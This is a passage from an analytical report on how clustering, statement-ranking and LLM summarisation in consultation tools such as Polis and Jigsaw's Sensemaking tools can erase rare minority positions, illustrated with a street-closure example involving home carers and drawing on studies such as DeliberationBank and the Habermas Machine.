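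### How four carers disappear from the map

In a small version of the street-closure example, 100 people vote on seven statements. Three statements are against the closure, two are for free buses, and two are for home-carer permits. Four of the voters are carers, who oppose the closure but want permits if it goes ahead. Everyone else rejects the permits, either because they want no exceptions or because they want to keep the street open to all cars.

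| Participants | Number | Against the closure (3 statements) | Free buses (2 statements) | Carers' permits (2 statements) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the closure | 25 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Supporters of the closure | 25 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Other opponents | 23 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Other opponents | 23 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Carers | 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Carers | 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

In the full table, the carers differ clearly from the other opponents. The distance between a carer and an opponent with the same view on buses is 2.8, compared with 3.5 between an opponent and a supporter. But PCA keeps only the two directions with the most variation, which correspond to views on the closure and the buses. It discards a third direction, which contains nearly all the disagreement about permits but only 5.5% of the total variation. On the resulting map, the distance between the carers and the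 other opponents falls to 0.2.

Real votes are much less regular than this, so ordinary differences between participants would hide such a small gap. K-means would probably find four groups of 25 and put two carers in each of the two groups of opponents, where they would make up 8% of the members. A report could accurately describe these groups as opponents who want free buses and opponents who don't, but readers couldn't tell from it that four people had voted together for permits.

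Missing votes make this worse. If a carer never sees the two statements about permits, the software fills in the average vote of −0.92, so the carer appears to reject them almost as firmly as everyone else. Filling in averages also makes a rarely seen statement even less likely to influence the PCA result. If only one participant in ten votes on it, its variation shrinks to about a tenth of what it would otherwise be.

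### Statements that few people see

A large conversation can have thousands of statements, while most participants vote on fewer than 100. Small and colleagues (2023) note that more than 90% of the vote matrix may then be empty. The order in which people see statements therefore affects which positions can gain support.

Suppose a carer submits a statement when only 200 of 5,000 participants have yet to join. If each of them votes on 40 statements chosen at random from 1,000, the carer's statement will receive about eight votes. Earlier participants could vote on it only if they came back.

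Polis tries to correct for this by choosing statements semi-randomly, with weights. In the 2021 paper, Small and colleagues define the weight of a statement as:

priority = [A × (1 − S) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

Here A is the estimated probability that a participant agrees, S is the estimated probability that they pass, E is higher for statements that help place people on the map, and N is the number of votes so far. The last factor favors new statements. It is 9 before any votes, 3 after ten votes and 1.5 after twenty.

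After that, the formula favours popular statements. Suppose two statements have 20 votes each. Sixteen people agree with the first and one agrees with the second, so the estimates of A are 17/22 and 2/22. If the other factors are equal, Polis is about 72 times as likely to show the first statement to the next participant. E can offset some of this disadvantage for a minority position that a third of participants hold, because the position divides people, but it does little for a statement that 5% support, which divides hardly anyone.

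A statement that includes a condition can also get less attention. Someone who agrees with only half of "Close the street, but give carers permits" may pass, which lowers the statement's priority. The developers suggest that an LLM could advise participants to split such statements in two, and they consider this perhaps the safest of their ideas for helping people write. But a carer who followed this advice would have one statement supporting the closure and another supporting permits, and neither would make the closure conditional on the permits.

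Moderators can remove a statement before anyone votes on it. In the Uber conversation, they rejected statements that were unclear, irrelevant or similar to existing ones. Goldberg and colleagues explain that moderators of very large conversations may need to remove near-duplicates so that votes aren't spread too thinly. But a moderator could easily judge "Carers need to drive to their clients" a duplicate of "Disabled people need car access". The 2023 paper reports that moderators have sometimes removed reasonable statements that challenged the framing of the question. It recommends that moderators remove only abusive statements and leave repetition to the software that chooses which statements people see.

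### What votes protect

Voting gives the most protection to points that few people raise but many accept. If one person writes that carers need permits, hundreds of residents who had never thought about home care might agree, and the statement would rise in the ranking. Free-text consultation software would count the same statement as one comment.

Polis also gives extra weight to agreement across groups. For each statement, it multiplies the estimated probabilities of agreement in all the opinion groups:

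consensus score = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ

Suppose one group has 900 members and the other has 100. The first statement has the support of 95% of the large group and 20% of the small one, and the second has the support of 70% of each. The first has more support overall, 87.5% compared with 70%. But its consensus score is 0.19, while the second scores 0.49, so the small group can keep a statement it rejects from reaching the top of the list.

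This protects only the groups that the algorithm finds. The four carers in the table have no factor of their own in the formula. If all four reject a statement and everyone else accepts it, its support is still 92% in each group of opponents and 100% elsewhere, so the statement will probably appear as a point of consensus.

Even if the carers belong to no visible group, an official can look up the statement about permits and see that four people agreed and 96 disagreed. If enough people saw the statement, this count is firmer evidence than a model's estimate of how many comments mention a theme. But it doesn't show why people voted as they did. Two opponents may vote alike, one because they want to park and the other because they visit clients, so members of an opinion group can share a stance for different reasons.

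### What the 2023 experiments tried

Polis's developers began work in 2012. At first they avoided software that interprets language because they thought it was too unreliable for short texts. In 2023, they and researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined what LLMs could add to Polis. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's model Claude and a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where about 2,000 of the 65,000 residents had discussed how to improve the area.

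| Task | What the researchers did | What they found | Main risks they named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting statements into topics | Claude listed topics for 50 statements at a time, then merged the lists | The list matched their expectations from manual analysis | Wrong topics or lost nuance |
| Summarising the conversation and its groups | Claude received statements with vote figures, first in batches and later all at once | The summaries agreed with manual analysis, and those made in one pass were much better | Invented details, political bias, missing perspectives |
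| Writing new consensus statements | Claude wrote six statements based on a summary | The tone was typical, but no participants voted on them | Too much machine influence, a return to majority rule |
| Predicting votes | A 170-billion-parameter model used up to 30 of a person's earlier votes | The predicted probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated | Misrepresenting unusual participants, replacing people with simulations |

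Small and colleagues also discussed using LLMs to flag abusive statements for moderators and to decide which statements each participant sees, but did not test either use on a live conversation. They want people, preferably including the participants being described, to check whatever a model produces. They also propose having a model rate how well a summary covers each statement, so that an analyst can find the statements the summary leaves out.

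The researchers measured accuracy only for the vote predictions. They judged the topics and summaries themselves by comparing them with earlier manual work. The models are now more than three years old, so the weaknesses in their writing may no longer apply. The risks that come from the design of the process are more likely to remain.

### Is sorting by topic a low-risk task?

The researchers listed their proposed uses from safest to riskiest, starting with topic sorting. For topic sorting, they foresaw only one risk, that topics "could either be inaccurate or miss important contextual nuance", and they wanted people to be able to review and change the topics. Treating topic sorting as the safest use is reasonable if topics only help an analyst find statements in a finished report, since a bad label does little harm when the analyst can still search the full list.

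Merging topics lost some detail even in the researchers' own experiment. Claude's intermediate list had separate topics for the lack of competition among businesses such as grocery stores and for the legalization of marijuana. The final list combined them as "Competition and legalization issues", where readers would be unlikely to look for either. Another intermediate topic, about annexed areas and districts, had no obvious counterpart in the final list. Anyone can check the merges because the researchers published both lists, but an organiser who saw only the final list could not.

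The risk increases once topics determine what people read. The same researchers, discussing how to choose statements for each participant, suggest using topics to promote newly emerging subjects and to avoid showing people many versions of one idea. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a real need for this, because repetition among large numbers of posts makes it hard for participants to find proposals they might support.

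Suppose the software shows each of 2,000 participants two random statements from every topic. "Disabled access" contains 100 statements, of which five are about home carers. Each of these five will receive about 40 votes. If the model had given home carers their own topic, each would have received about 800. One labelling decision therefore changes the number of votes per statement twentyfold, and correcting the report later cannot recover the missing votes.

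Sorting statements by topic is low-risk when it only helps readers browse a report, but not when it determines which statements participants see. In that case, it would be safer to check the topics first and to keep showing some statements at random regardless of topic.

Topics could also help rare positions if the software used them to limit the influence of repetition. Each statement has its own column, so an issue with many similar statements has a large effect on the map. The researchers propose giving less weight to a statement that closely resembles others, so that newer subjects can influence the groups. In the example with 100 participants, this would reduce the influence of the three statements against the closure, but also of the two about permits, so it might not be enough to separate the carers.

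### Descriptions of opinion groups

An opinion group is just a set of points on a map until someone describes it. In the first experiments, Claude's descriptions were vague. One summary said that a group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", which doesn't tell a reader what the group thought should happen. Another said that "a few lighthearted or isolated comments" had shown no clear agreement or disagreement. A summary like this could group the carers' statement with jokes, because their statement would be isolated too.

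When a newer version of Claude received all the statements at once, it described specific disagreements and called one group more progressive and the other more conservative. The researchers considered this a marked improvement. Such labels make a group easy to recognise, but they encourage readers to assume that its members agree on everything progressives or conservatives usually believe. Readers could then miss that someone who votes with the conservatives on most issues wants more spending on home care.

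Claude could not have found that person from the prompt, which gave the percentages of each group that agreed and disagreed with each statement but no individual votes. In the street-closure example, the prompt would show that 8% of a group supported each of the two statements about permits. It would not show whether the same two people supported both, which would suggest a shared position, or whether four people supported one each.

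A model's own opinions could also affect its descriptions. When the researchers had Claude vote on the Bowling Green statements, it voted more like the socially progressive group than the other group, and the difference was statistically significant. They did not test whether this made its summaries less fair to the other group. Any organiser could repeat the voting test cheaply with a current model, but would first have to identify any group as small as the carers.

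A more basic objection is that a fluent description can suggest more unity than the votes contain. In *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026), the leader of a Dutch civic association explains that it stopped using Polis after one trial because he could see no substantive connection between the statements on which the software had reported consensus. Connor argues that adding LLMs would create "illusions of consensus" by producing general statements that most people can accept. Some of Claude's proposed statements fit this criticism, such as one about everyone wanting a safe, supportive and thriving community. Nearly everyone in the street-closure consultation could agree with that statement, but the council would learn nothing about carers from it.

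Connor relied mainly on published papers, interviews and talks, and found no other public criticism like the Dutch organiser's. His experience supports the simple safeguard of printing a group's typical statements and vote counts beside any prose description, so that readers can judge whether the statements belong together. It doesn't show that Polis groups are usually incoherent.

### How Jigsaw's Sensemaking tools choose what to report

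Polis's standard report lists statements and vote charts for each group and for points of agreement. Connor writes that Polis does not currently use LLMs, although its developers are experimenting with them. This may be changing, since mySociety's *Q&A for ‘Tech for deliberation and participation’ TICTeC 2025 session* links to a preview of Polis 2.0. Organisers can already get written summaries by running their Polis data through a separate tool.

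Jigsaw, an incubator within Google, developed one such tool. According to Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation*, it turns large numbers of statements and votes into a report within minutes, and organisers have used it for a more recent conversation in Bowling Green. Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* for version 1.0.0 describes three main steps, in which an LLM identifies topics and subtopics, assigns each statement to one or more of them, and writes summaries.

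The summary of each subtopic has two parts, which treat rare positions differently. To write the first part, the model reads all the statements in the subtopic, ignores the votes and describes up to five themes. A statement about home carers that received only eight votes can influence this part, but the model may fill the five themes with other points about disabled access.

The second part describes common ground and differences of opinion. The software selects statements for it by their votes alone and leaves out any with fewer than 20 votes. This minimum is sound, because two votes in favour of a statement are no evidence of broad support. It counts all votes, whether people agreed or not, so it doesn't exclude a statement just for being unpopular.

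It does exclude statements that too few people saw. The average number of votes per statement is:

average votes = participants × votes per participant / statements

If 500 participants each cast 30 votes on a pool of 1,000 statements, each statement receives 15 votes on average, and most would probably miss the 20-vote threshold. Organisers could reduce the problem by showing statements with 10 to 19 votes to more people before closing the conversation. They could also list statements that remain below 20 votes as "too few votes to assess", to distinguish them from statements that participants rejected.

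A rare statement that passes the threshold may still not appear, because the software selects the clearest examples of agreement and disagreement. If 4% of people support permits and 96% oppose them, a statement in favor of permits isn't common ground, and it divides opinion less sharply than one with an even split. It could easily be left out of both selections.

The report also has an overview, which condenses the themes of all the subtopics, and a section on the five subtopics with the most statements. A subtopic about home carers with only five statements would be unlikely to appear in that section, even if thousands of people had voted for those statements. Ranking by number of statements favors the subjects people wrote about most often, which is the bias that voting was supposed to reduce. Ranking some of the subtopics by their support across groups would make better use of the votes.

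Jigsaw cites the statements behind each account of common ground and differences, so readers can check the wording and the votes. This helps them detect a false summary, but they can't use the citations to find statements that the summary left out. Jigsaw has also checked the model's text for invented content, manually and with automatic raters.

It reports that statements receive the same topics in about 90% of repeated runs. If each of five statements about home carers had an independent 90% chance of keeping its topic, all five would keep their topics only 59% of the time. A model could also be consistent but inaccurate, for example by filing statements about home carers under "disabled access" in every run.

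How organisers use the report also affects whether minority views are considered. According to the directory civictech.guide, a pilot in Chattanooga, Tennessee, uses the tools to find the proposals with the broadest support, which a group of residents then develops into policy. That suits a city looking for popular ideas about parks and transit, but if the residents received only those proposals, they might never discuss a serious objection raised by a few people.

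### Predicted votes

Most of the vote matrix is empty, and a model's predictions of the missing votes could improve the map and help the software choose which statements to show next. Remesh already infers missing opinions by combining existing votes with embeddings of the statements. Using embeddings this way needs care because a statement and its opposite can have almost identical embeddings, as the 2023 paper confirms for Polis.

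In the 2023 experiment, the model received a participant's earlier votes and estimated the probability that the person would agree with another statement. The predictions were almost perfectly calibrated. When a calibrated model gives votes a 90% chance of agreement, about 90% of them are agreements. In most cases the model was at least 90% confident.

A well-calibrated model can still make bad predictions for people with rare positions. In the table above, 50 people oppose the closure, and four of them are carers. Suppose the model is given their votes on the closure and the buses, but not on permits. It could assign each of the 50 an 8% chance of supporting permits, which would be perfectly calibrated because four of the 50, the carers, support them. But for each carer, the model would assign a 92% probability to the wrong answer.

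If the tool records each person's most likely vote, reported support for permits falls from four people to zero. If it adds up these probabilities instead, the total is correct, since 50 × 0.08 is 4. But every opponent still has the same predicted vote, so the map can't show that four of them belong together.

Small and colleagues recognise that predictions may systematically misrepresent people who don't fit familiar ideological patterns. They report calibration across all statements but no separate error for minority participants, so the size of the problem remains unknown. An organiser could measure it by hiding some real votes, predicting them, and comparing the errors for people with rare positions with those for everyone else. This would require enough votes from people with rare positions, which may mean combining several conversations.

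The researchers suggest showing real and predicted totals separately, adding error margins, or using only high-confidence predictions. Separate totals would protect the carers best, because readers could see that four real votes had become zero. The confidence rule would help little here, because the model's wrong predictions for the carers have 92% confidence. It could also exclude people who are hard to predict, and these people are more likely to hold unusual combinations of views.

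Predictions can also affect who stays in the conversation. The researchers propose a progress bar to show participants how well Polis has captured their views, but warn that an overconfident model could encourage people to leave early. A carer whose first ten votes looked like those of any other opponent might see a nearly full bar and leave before the statement about permits appeared.

They object most strongly to replacing participants altogether. They write that it would be "catastrophic" for simulated people to stand in for whole groups of real ones, and they reject the practice as both unethical and inaccurate. A simulation can only reproduce views the model already associates with that kind of person, which is a problem for rare positions. The model may associate opponents of street closures with worries about parking and trade, but nothing would lead it to produce the care worker with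 the hoist.

The same technique could be more useful for finding rare positions than for filling in missing votes. The researchers suggest using a summary to predict how participants voted, then looking for the people whose votes were predicted badly. If a summary described the opponents only in terms of shops and parking, the four carers' votes for permits would show up as prediction errors. An analyst could then read the carers' other votes and any statements they had written, and ask the remaining participants to vote on those statements before the conversation closed.

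## Writing the summary: how well small positions are represented

Suppose every earlier step in the street-closure consultation has worked, so "Home carers" is on the list of themes with a correct count of 25 and the right comments assigned to it. A model then turns the table of themes into a page or two of prose for the council. This summary can still leave out the carers, because the model isn't required to mention every row of the table.

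### How a theme disappears from the text

The simplest reason summaries lose small positions is limited space. If a 600-word summary gave each theme words in proportion to its share of the comments, home carers would get three words. But a model either gives a theme at least a phrase or leaves it out, and a prompt that asks for "the main points" makes leaving it out more likely. Tools also usually put the largest themes first, so anyone shortening the summary would tend to start cutting near the end, where the carers appear.

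A summary can also reduce a theme to a vague phrase. "Some participants were concerned about access" could describe the 25 carers, the other 475 people who wrote about disabled access, or all 500. A council officer can't tell from it how many people were concerned, who needs access or what would help them. The tool had already separated the two groups, so the distinction was lost in writing the summary.

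Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* that models often reconcile conflicting opinions as they write, so the majority view dominates and the summary suggests more agreement than there was. They stress that the model has all the information it needs but loses the minority view when combining it. In the street-closure case, a model might write that participants wanted "a safer street that stays accessible to everyone", which leaves out both the carers' objection and their reason for it.

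Readers can easily miss what a well-written summary leaves out. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared summaries by people and by five LLMs on five sets of general texts, not public opinions. Human annotators preferred the human summaries, and so did the LLMs when they acted as judges, in 70% to 95% of comparisons. In this study, the human summaries were more informative and more faithful to the source, while several models matched or slightly beat them on coherence and conciseness.

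### Why an average score hides the loss

One way to measure the loss is the representativeness score, which rates how well a summary captures each participant's own opinion. Developers usually average this score over all participants, so small groups have little effect on the result.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and everyone in the consultation scores 0.6. An editor then deletes the sentence about home carers, and the scores of the 25 carers fall to 0.2. The mean over 5,000 people changes by:

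25 × (0.6 − 0.2) / 5,000 = 0.002

The mean falls from 0.600 to 0.598, although the summary has become useless to every carer. An average for each theme would show the problem, because "home carers" would score 0.2 while all the others stayed at 0.6. This works only if the carers have their own theme. If an earlier step merged them into "disabled access", the average for that theme would fall only from 0.60 to 0.58. Listing the lowest-scoring 1% of comments would reveal the carers in either case, since those 50 comments would include all 25 of theirs.

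### How the DeliberationBank study measured representation

The most direct evidence about this step comes from Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*. They asked a different group of 300 people in the United States to write an opinion on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative impact. The other five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed the participant's life. The 3,000 opinions form the core of the DeliberationBank dataset.

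Five LLMs then wrote 750 summaries of subsets of these opinions. For each summary, the researchers recruited six new people, 4,500 in total. Each of them wrote an opinion on the question before reading the summary and then rated the summary from 1 ("poor") to 5 ("good") in four respects:

- how far it reflected their own perspective (the representativeness score);
- how informative it was;
- how neutral it was;
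- whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

They also compared the summary with another one on the same question.

Recruiting people to rate every later summary would have been too expensive, so Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, on 80% of the human judgements. It predicts the four ratings a person would give a summary, based on the question and that person's opinion. Each prediction takes about 0.03 seconds, compared with more than 8 seconds for most LLMs the researchers tried as judges. Scoring one summary against all 5,000 comments on the street closure would take DeliberationJudge two and a half minutes and a typical LLM about 11 hours.

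The predictions run from 0 to 1, a scale the researchers widened to fit comparisons between summaries as well as ratings. A rating of 1 becomes 0.25, a rating of 3 becomes 0.5 and a rating of 5 becomes 0.75. Small differences therefore matter more than they appear to, as 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point on the original five-point scale. The carers' fall from 0.6 to 0.2 would be roughly from "slightly good" to "poor".

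With this judge, Zhu and colleagues tested 18 LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several sizes of Qwen3. Each model summarised between 10 and 300 opinions on each question, three times at each sample size. Averaged over the four ratings, the scores ranged from 0.550 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.622 for GPT-5-mini, or about 3.4 to 4.0 on the five-point scale, with margins of error between 0.003 and 0.006. Leaving out the 25 carers would lower a model's score on one of the four ratings by 0.002, which is too little to distinguish it in this ranking from an otherwise identical model that included them.

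Scores rose as the input grew from 10 to about 100 opinions and then stopped improving. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models don't make use of much larger inputs. It may also be that 100 opinions already contain most of the common positions and the next 200 mainly repeat them. The average score doesn't measure what happens to rare positions as the input grows. A position that 0.5% of people hold would appear in one or two of 300 opinions, and losing it would barely affect the score.

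### Self-declared minorities and unusual comments

To study small positions directly, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked each participant whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. They counted those who answered "yes" as the minority and everyone else, including the unsure, as the majority. The models then summarised all 1,000 opinions on each question.

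Every model represented the self-declared minority less well. The gap in the representativeness score was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, or roughly 0.6 and 0.2 points on the five-point scale. The researchers attribute the larger gap on tariffs to the smaller number of self-declared minority opinions on that question, which made them easier to overlook.

But people can be wrong about being in the minority. Someone who believes few Americans share their view of tariffs may have written much the same as 300 others in the dataset. Zhu and colleagues therefore also identified opinions that were unusual in content. They turned each opinion into an embedding and calculated its local outlier factor, which is the average density of texts around its nearest neighbours divided by the density around the opinion itself. A value near 1 means the two densities are similar, while a value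 well above 1 means the opinion is relatively isolated.

As a control, the researchers also compared randomly chosen groups of the same size. They later repeated the outlier test on all ten questions, with 300 opinions for each:

| Group compared with the other participants | Gap on two questions (1,000 opinions each) | Average gap on ten questions (300 opinions each) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared minority | Up to 0.08 on tariffs, about 0.02 on AI | Not applicable |
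| Unusual opinions (outliers) | 0.03 and 0.04 | 0.036 |
| Random group | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 |

The gap for unusual opinions was about 30 times the gap for random groups, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The average gap was similar for all 18 models, between 0.031 and 0.040, so choosing a different one of them would have done little to reduce it.

The people who said they were in a minority and the outliers overlapped by less than 10%. The care worker with the hoist, for example, may assume that everyone would agree with her if they thought about it. So a consultation team can't find rare positions by asking people whether they are in a minority.

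The outlier test doesn't fully match the carers' case either, because it is better at finding isolated comments than small groups. If the test looks at each comment's 20 nearest neighbours and the 25 carers write in similar terms, all of a carer's neighbours could be other carers. Her comment would then appear to be in a crowded area, and the test would put her in the majority. Many isolated comments in a real consultation would also be irrelevant, and a good summary should leave those out.

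We also can't infer much about any particular person from an average gap of 0.04. Every unusual opinion could have lost 0.04, which its holder would hardly notice. It would be much worse for a council if one in ten had lost 0.4, as the carers did in the example, and the other nine had lost nothing, but the average would be the same.

The models also had no instruction to look for minority views. Their instructions were to write an overall summary of the comments, give any statistics as percentages, and leave out the number of participants. The gaps therefore show what models do by default, and a prompt that requires the summary to include every distinct reason might narrow them.

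### How far to trust the judge

These results depend on DeliberationJudge, whose predictions had an average correlation of about 0.48 with individual people's ratings. For representativeness alone, the correlation was 0.50, so the predictions account for about a quarter of the variation in those ratings. LLMs did worse at the same task. Even GPT-5, given five worked examples, reached only 0.42.

This does limited damage to comparisons between groups. People's ratings are noisy, so nobody could predict them perfectly, and random errors largely cancel out when the researchers average hundreds of scores. But averaging doesn't remove an error that always goes in the same direction. DeliberationJudge may give lower scores to unusual opinions because it saw few of them in training, even when the summary covers them. The random groups can't rule this out, since they contain mostly ordinary opinions.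 To check, the researchers could add a sentence about an unusual opinion to a summary and see whether its score rises, or find outliers among the 4,500 human raters and compare the ratings those people actually gave.

DeliberationJudge's training also did not match its test. No participant in the study judged a summary of a discussion that included their own comment, so if a rater's reason was missing, the model may have left it out, or nobody may have written it. As a reasonable shortcut, DeliberationJudge learned from these ratings how well an opinion and a summary fit together, and then scored opinions that the models had received.

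The rating question, which asks people to rate how far the summary reflects their perspective, has a further weakness for positions like the carers'. A carer who reads that "many residents opposed the closure because of disabled access" may give the summary a 4 because she also opposes the closure, even though her reason is missing. The representativeness score is therefore better at detecting when a stance is missing than when positions have been merged, and the gaps in the study may understate the loss of reasons.

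Without more training, DeliberationJudge is also unsuitable for a new consultation, such as a council's on street closures. Zhu and colleagues tried it on two further questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, with 100 new raters for each. Its rank correlation with human ratings of representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20. The correlation for a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on the same data fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

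The judge is more reliable when it ranks whole models, but only slightly so for representativeness. Across the five models that people had rated, its representativeness ranking had a correlation of 0.6 with the human ranking. With only five models, a random ranking would reach at least that correlation more than one time in six.

The evidence for a gap is still fairly strong, because the gap appears under two definitions of a minority and in all 18 models. Its size is much less certain, because the detailed tests covered two American questions and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better or worse.

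### Does the order of the comments matter?

Zhu and colleagues' introduction lists sensitivity to input order among the paper's main findings. Enríquez and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that study, later cited it as evidence that LLM summaries depend on order. If this were true, a carer whose comment came late in the file could have less influence than one who answered on the first day.

The appendix of the current version does not support the claim. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini and a Qwen3 model the first 500 and then all 1,000 opinions on tariffs and on AI, and calculated the average representativeness score for each group of 20 places in the list. The scores rose and fell with no consistent trend, and the researchers conclude that position in the list is not a major source of bias in their setting. The appendix is the only part of the paper that describes measuring order effects,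 so it should carry more weight than the introduction, and it would be inaccurate to cite the study as having found order bias.

However, it hasn't ruled out an effect of comment order on rare positions. If 300 people throughout a list make the same point, each gets roughly the same score wherever their comment appears, because the other 299 keep the point in the summary. Order is more likely to matter for a point that only three people make, but most groups of 20 places would contain none of those three. A better test would shuffle the 5,000 comments ten times, have the model write a summary each time and count how many summaries mention home carers.

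### What other tests count as fair

Most other research on fairness in opinion summaries compares two sides. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) treat a summary as fair if it gives each side the same share as the source does. They tested five models on sets of eight Amazon reviews and sets of 30 political tweets. The two sides were equal in a third of the sets, and one side had 75% of the texts in the rest.

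The proposed remedy is to have the model first work out how many texts are on each side, then write a summary that reflects those numbers. The benefits were small and uneven. Combined with an instruction to think step by step, the method reduced the rate of unfair summaries for GPT-4o-mini from 55.2% to 51.4%. Without that instruction, it raised the rate for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 57.2% to 62.2%. One likely problem is that small models count badly. A consultation tool could avoid this by giving the model the counts from theme mapping.

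*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) uses a different standard. Its human evaluators compared two summaries of product reviews and chose the one that covered negative and positive opinions more equally. Under this standard, a side with few reviews could deserve as much space as a side with many.

Neither standard guarantees the carers a mention. If 3,000 people opposed the closure and 2,000 supported it, a summary could give the two sides 60% and 40% of its words, or half each, without mentioning home care. Applying the proportional standard to each reason instead of each side would be even worse, because it would give the carers only the three words calculated earlier. A rare position needs at least one clear sentence, however few people hold it.

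Summaries can also represent some speakers less accurately than others. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that LLM summaries of European Parliament debates were less faithful to speakers of languages with less training data, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official translations. Claude models' summaries in particular covered more of what left-of-centre parties had said. A similar effect could weaken the point of any carers who write in a second language, though it may differ for consultation comments, which are much shorter than parliamentary speeches.

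### Minority views in the Habermas Machine

The best evidence that models can treat minorities fairly comes from small groups. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system they built, the Habermas Machine, with more than 5,000 people in the UK. In groups of about five, participants privately wrote opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show the group. Participants ranked those drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used the criticisms to revise it.

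The researchers measured whose views the statements reflected by using embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line between agreement and disagreement. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and the first statements gave its opinions a proportional weight of 0.29. In the statements revised after the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36, which was more than the minority's share.

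Tessler and colleagues also compared the system with human mediators. In each of 75 groups, one member acted as mediator, with instructions and the promise of a bonus for writing statements that the others liked. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. A separate set of 155 raters found that it captured the majority's perspective better than the human statements did, and their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the minority view was included. This is evidence against the idea that LLMs inevitably erase minority views, and human writers can omit them too. However, the mediators were not professionals, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there was none.

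These results are compatible with the gaps in DeliberationBank because the tasks are very different. The average opinion had 65 words and the average statement about 126, so the system condensed five opinions to roughly two-fifths of their length. If the 5,000 comments on the street closure were equally long, a 1,000-word summary would be 0.3% of their length. In a group of five, a minority of 29% is one or two people, whose views the system can address individually. The developers also trained the system to write statements that every member would endorse, whereas the models in DeliberationBank followed a short general prompt.

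The measure of minority weight also records only stance. If a carer were in a group with four other opponents of the closure, the group would have no minority, and the statement could omit her reason without affecting the measure.

Small groups could still help the carers. If the council divided 5,000 people into 1,000 groups of five, up to 25 groups would include a carer, who would make up a fifth of her group and could object if its statement ignored her. Someone would then have to summarise 1,000 statements, but home carers might appear in 2.5% of them, compared with 0.5% of the original comments. Tessler and colleagues suggest that newer models could also handle hundreds of people in one group, since a thousand opinions would fit into one prompt. However, they tested only groups of up to five, and one large group would bring back the problem of space.

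### Deciding the content before the model writes

A tool can set a summary's content before a model writes any of it. Aghaebe and colleagues did this with film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. Critics disagreed on at least one aspect of about 40% of the films. An LLM first reduced each review to positive or negative judgements on up to seven aspects, such as plot and pacing. Software then calculated the set of judgements that differed least from the reviews as a whole. Finally, an LLM turned each of these judgements into a sentence and combined the sentences into a paragraph.

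This produced more consistent results across models than asking the LLM to reconcile the reviews itself. Without the extra step, GPT-5 and one of the Qwen models represented disagreement reasonably well, but some other models did much worse. A government that can't always use the strongest model therefore has good reason to separate the two tasks.

A consultation would need a different rule for combining opinions. If the software adds up the differences, the set of judgements with the lowest total is what most reviewers thought about each aspect, so a position that 0.5% of people hold would disappear before the model wrote anything. The fixed list of aspects has the same weakness as any fixed list of themes.

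A simpler rule is to require at least one sentence for every theme. The software could send the model one theme at a time, with its comments, and join the resulting sentences. Thirty themes at 25 words each would take 750 words, a reasonable length for a summary. But in the driving-test consultation, officials approved an average of 64 rare themes per question. Covering those would add 1,600 words per question, so long lists of rare themes would have to go in a table or annex.

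The rule should also specify what the sentence must include. "Some participants mentioned home carers" would satisfy it, but the council would learn little from it. The prompt could require who is affected, why, and any change participants asked for. The sentence about the carers might then read, "Home carers drive from client to client with equipment and could not reach people on this street, so some asked for permits." Even this rule can't restore a position that an earlier step lost.

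### Stated counts and linked quotations

Replacing "some participants" with "25 of 5,000 participants" removes most of the vagueness. Software should copy the number from the theme mapping results, since an LLM that estimates it while writing may get it wrong. Counts are also more informative than rounded percentages when numbers are small, because "under 1%" of 5,000 could mean anywhere from one person to 49.

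Exact numbers have drawbacks. An official who sees that only 25 people mentioned home care may dismiss the point, and a precise number can hide errors in the theme mapping. A summary could give the argument before the number and note that the count comes from people who chose to respond.

A quotation can preserve details that the model's paraphrase loses. If the summary quotes the care worker who brings a hoist in her car, the reader learns why a bus would not help her. The software should copy quotations from the comments and check that they match, so that the model can't reword or invent them. It should also print the position's count next to the quotation, because one vivid story can make a position seem more common than it is.

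To help people find what a summary leaves out, the tool would need to link every comment to the sentence that covers it. Links from each sentence to the comments behind it, like Jigsaw's citations, don't show what is missing. If 200 of the 5,000 comments linked to no sentence, an official could read them in an afternoon and would probably come across the carers.

Getting software to make these reverse links reliably is difficult. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no passage in the summary to inspect. They try to detect omissions by altering one fact in the source and measuring whether the summary depends on it. They tested the method with four models on 80 matched pairs of covered and omitted facts from meetings. After they allowed for the effect of harmless rewording, the method scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at distinguishing covered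 facts from omitted ones, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An LLM that compares each comment with the summary might do better, but it could easily accept a sentence about disabled access as covering a comment about home carers.

### Asking participants whether they find their view

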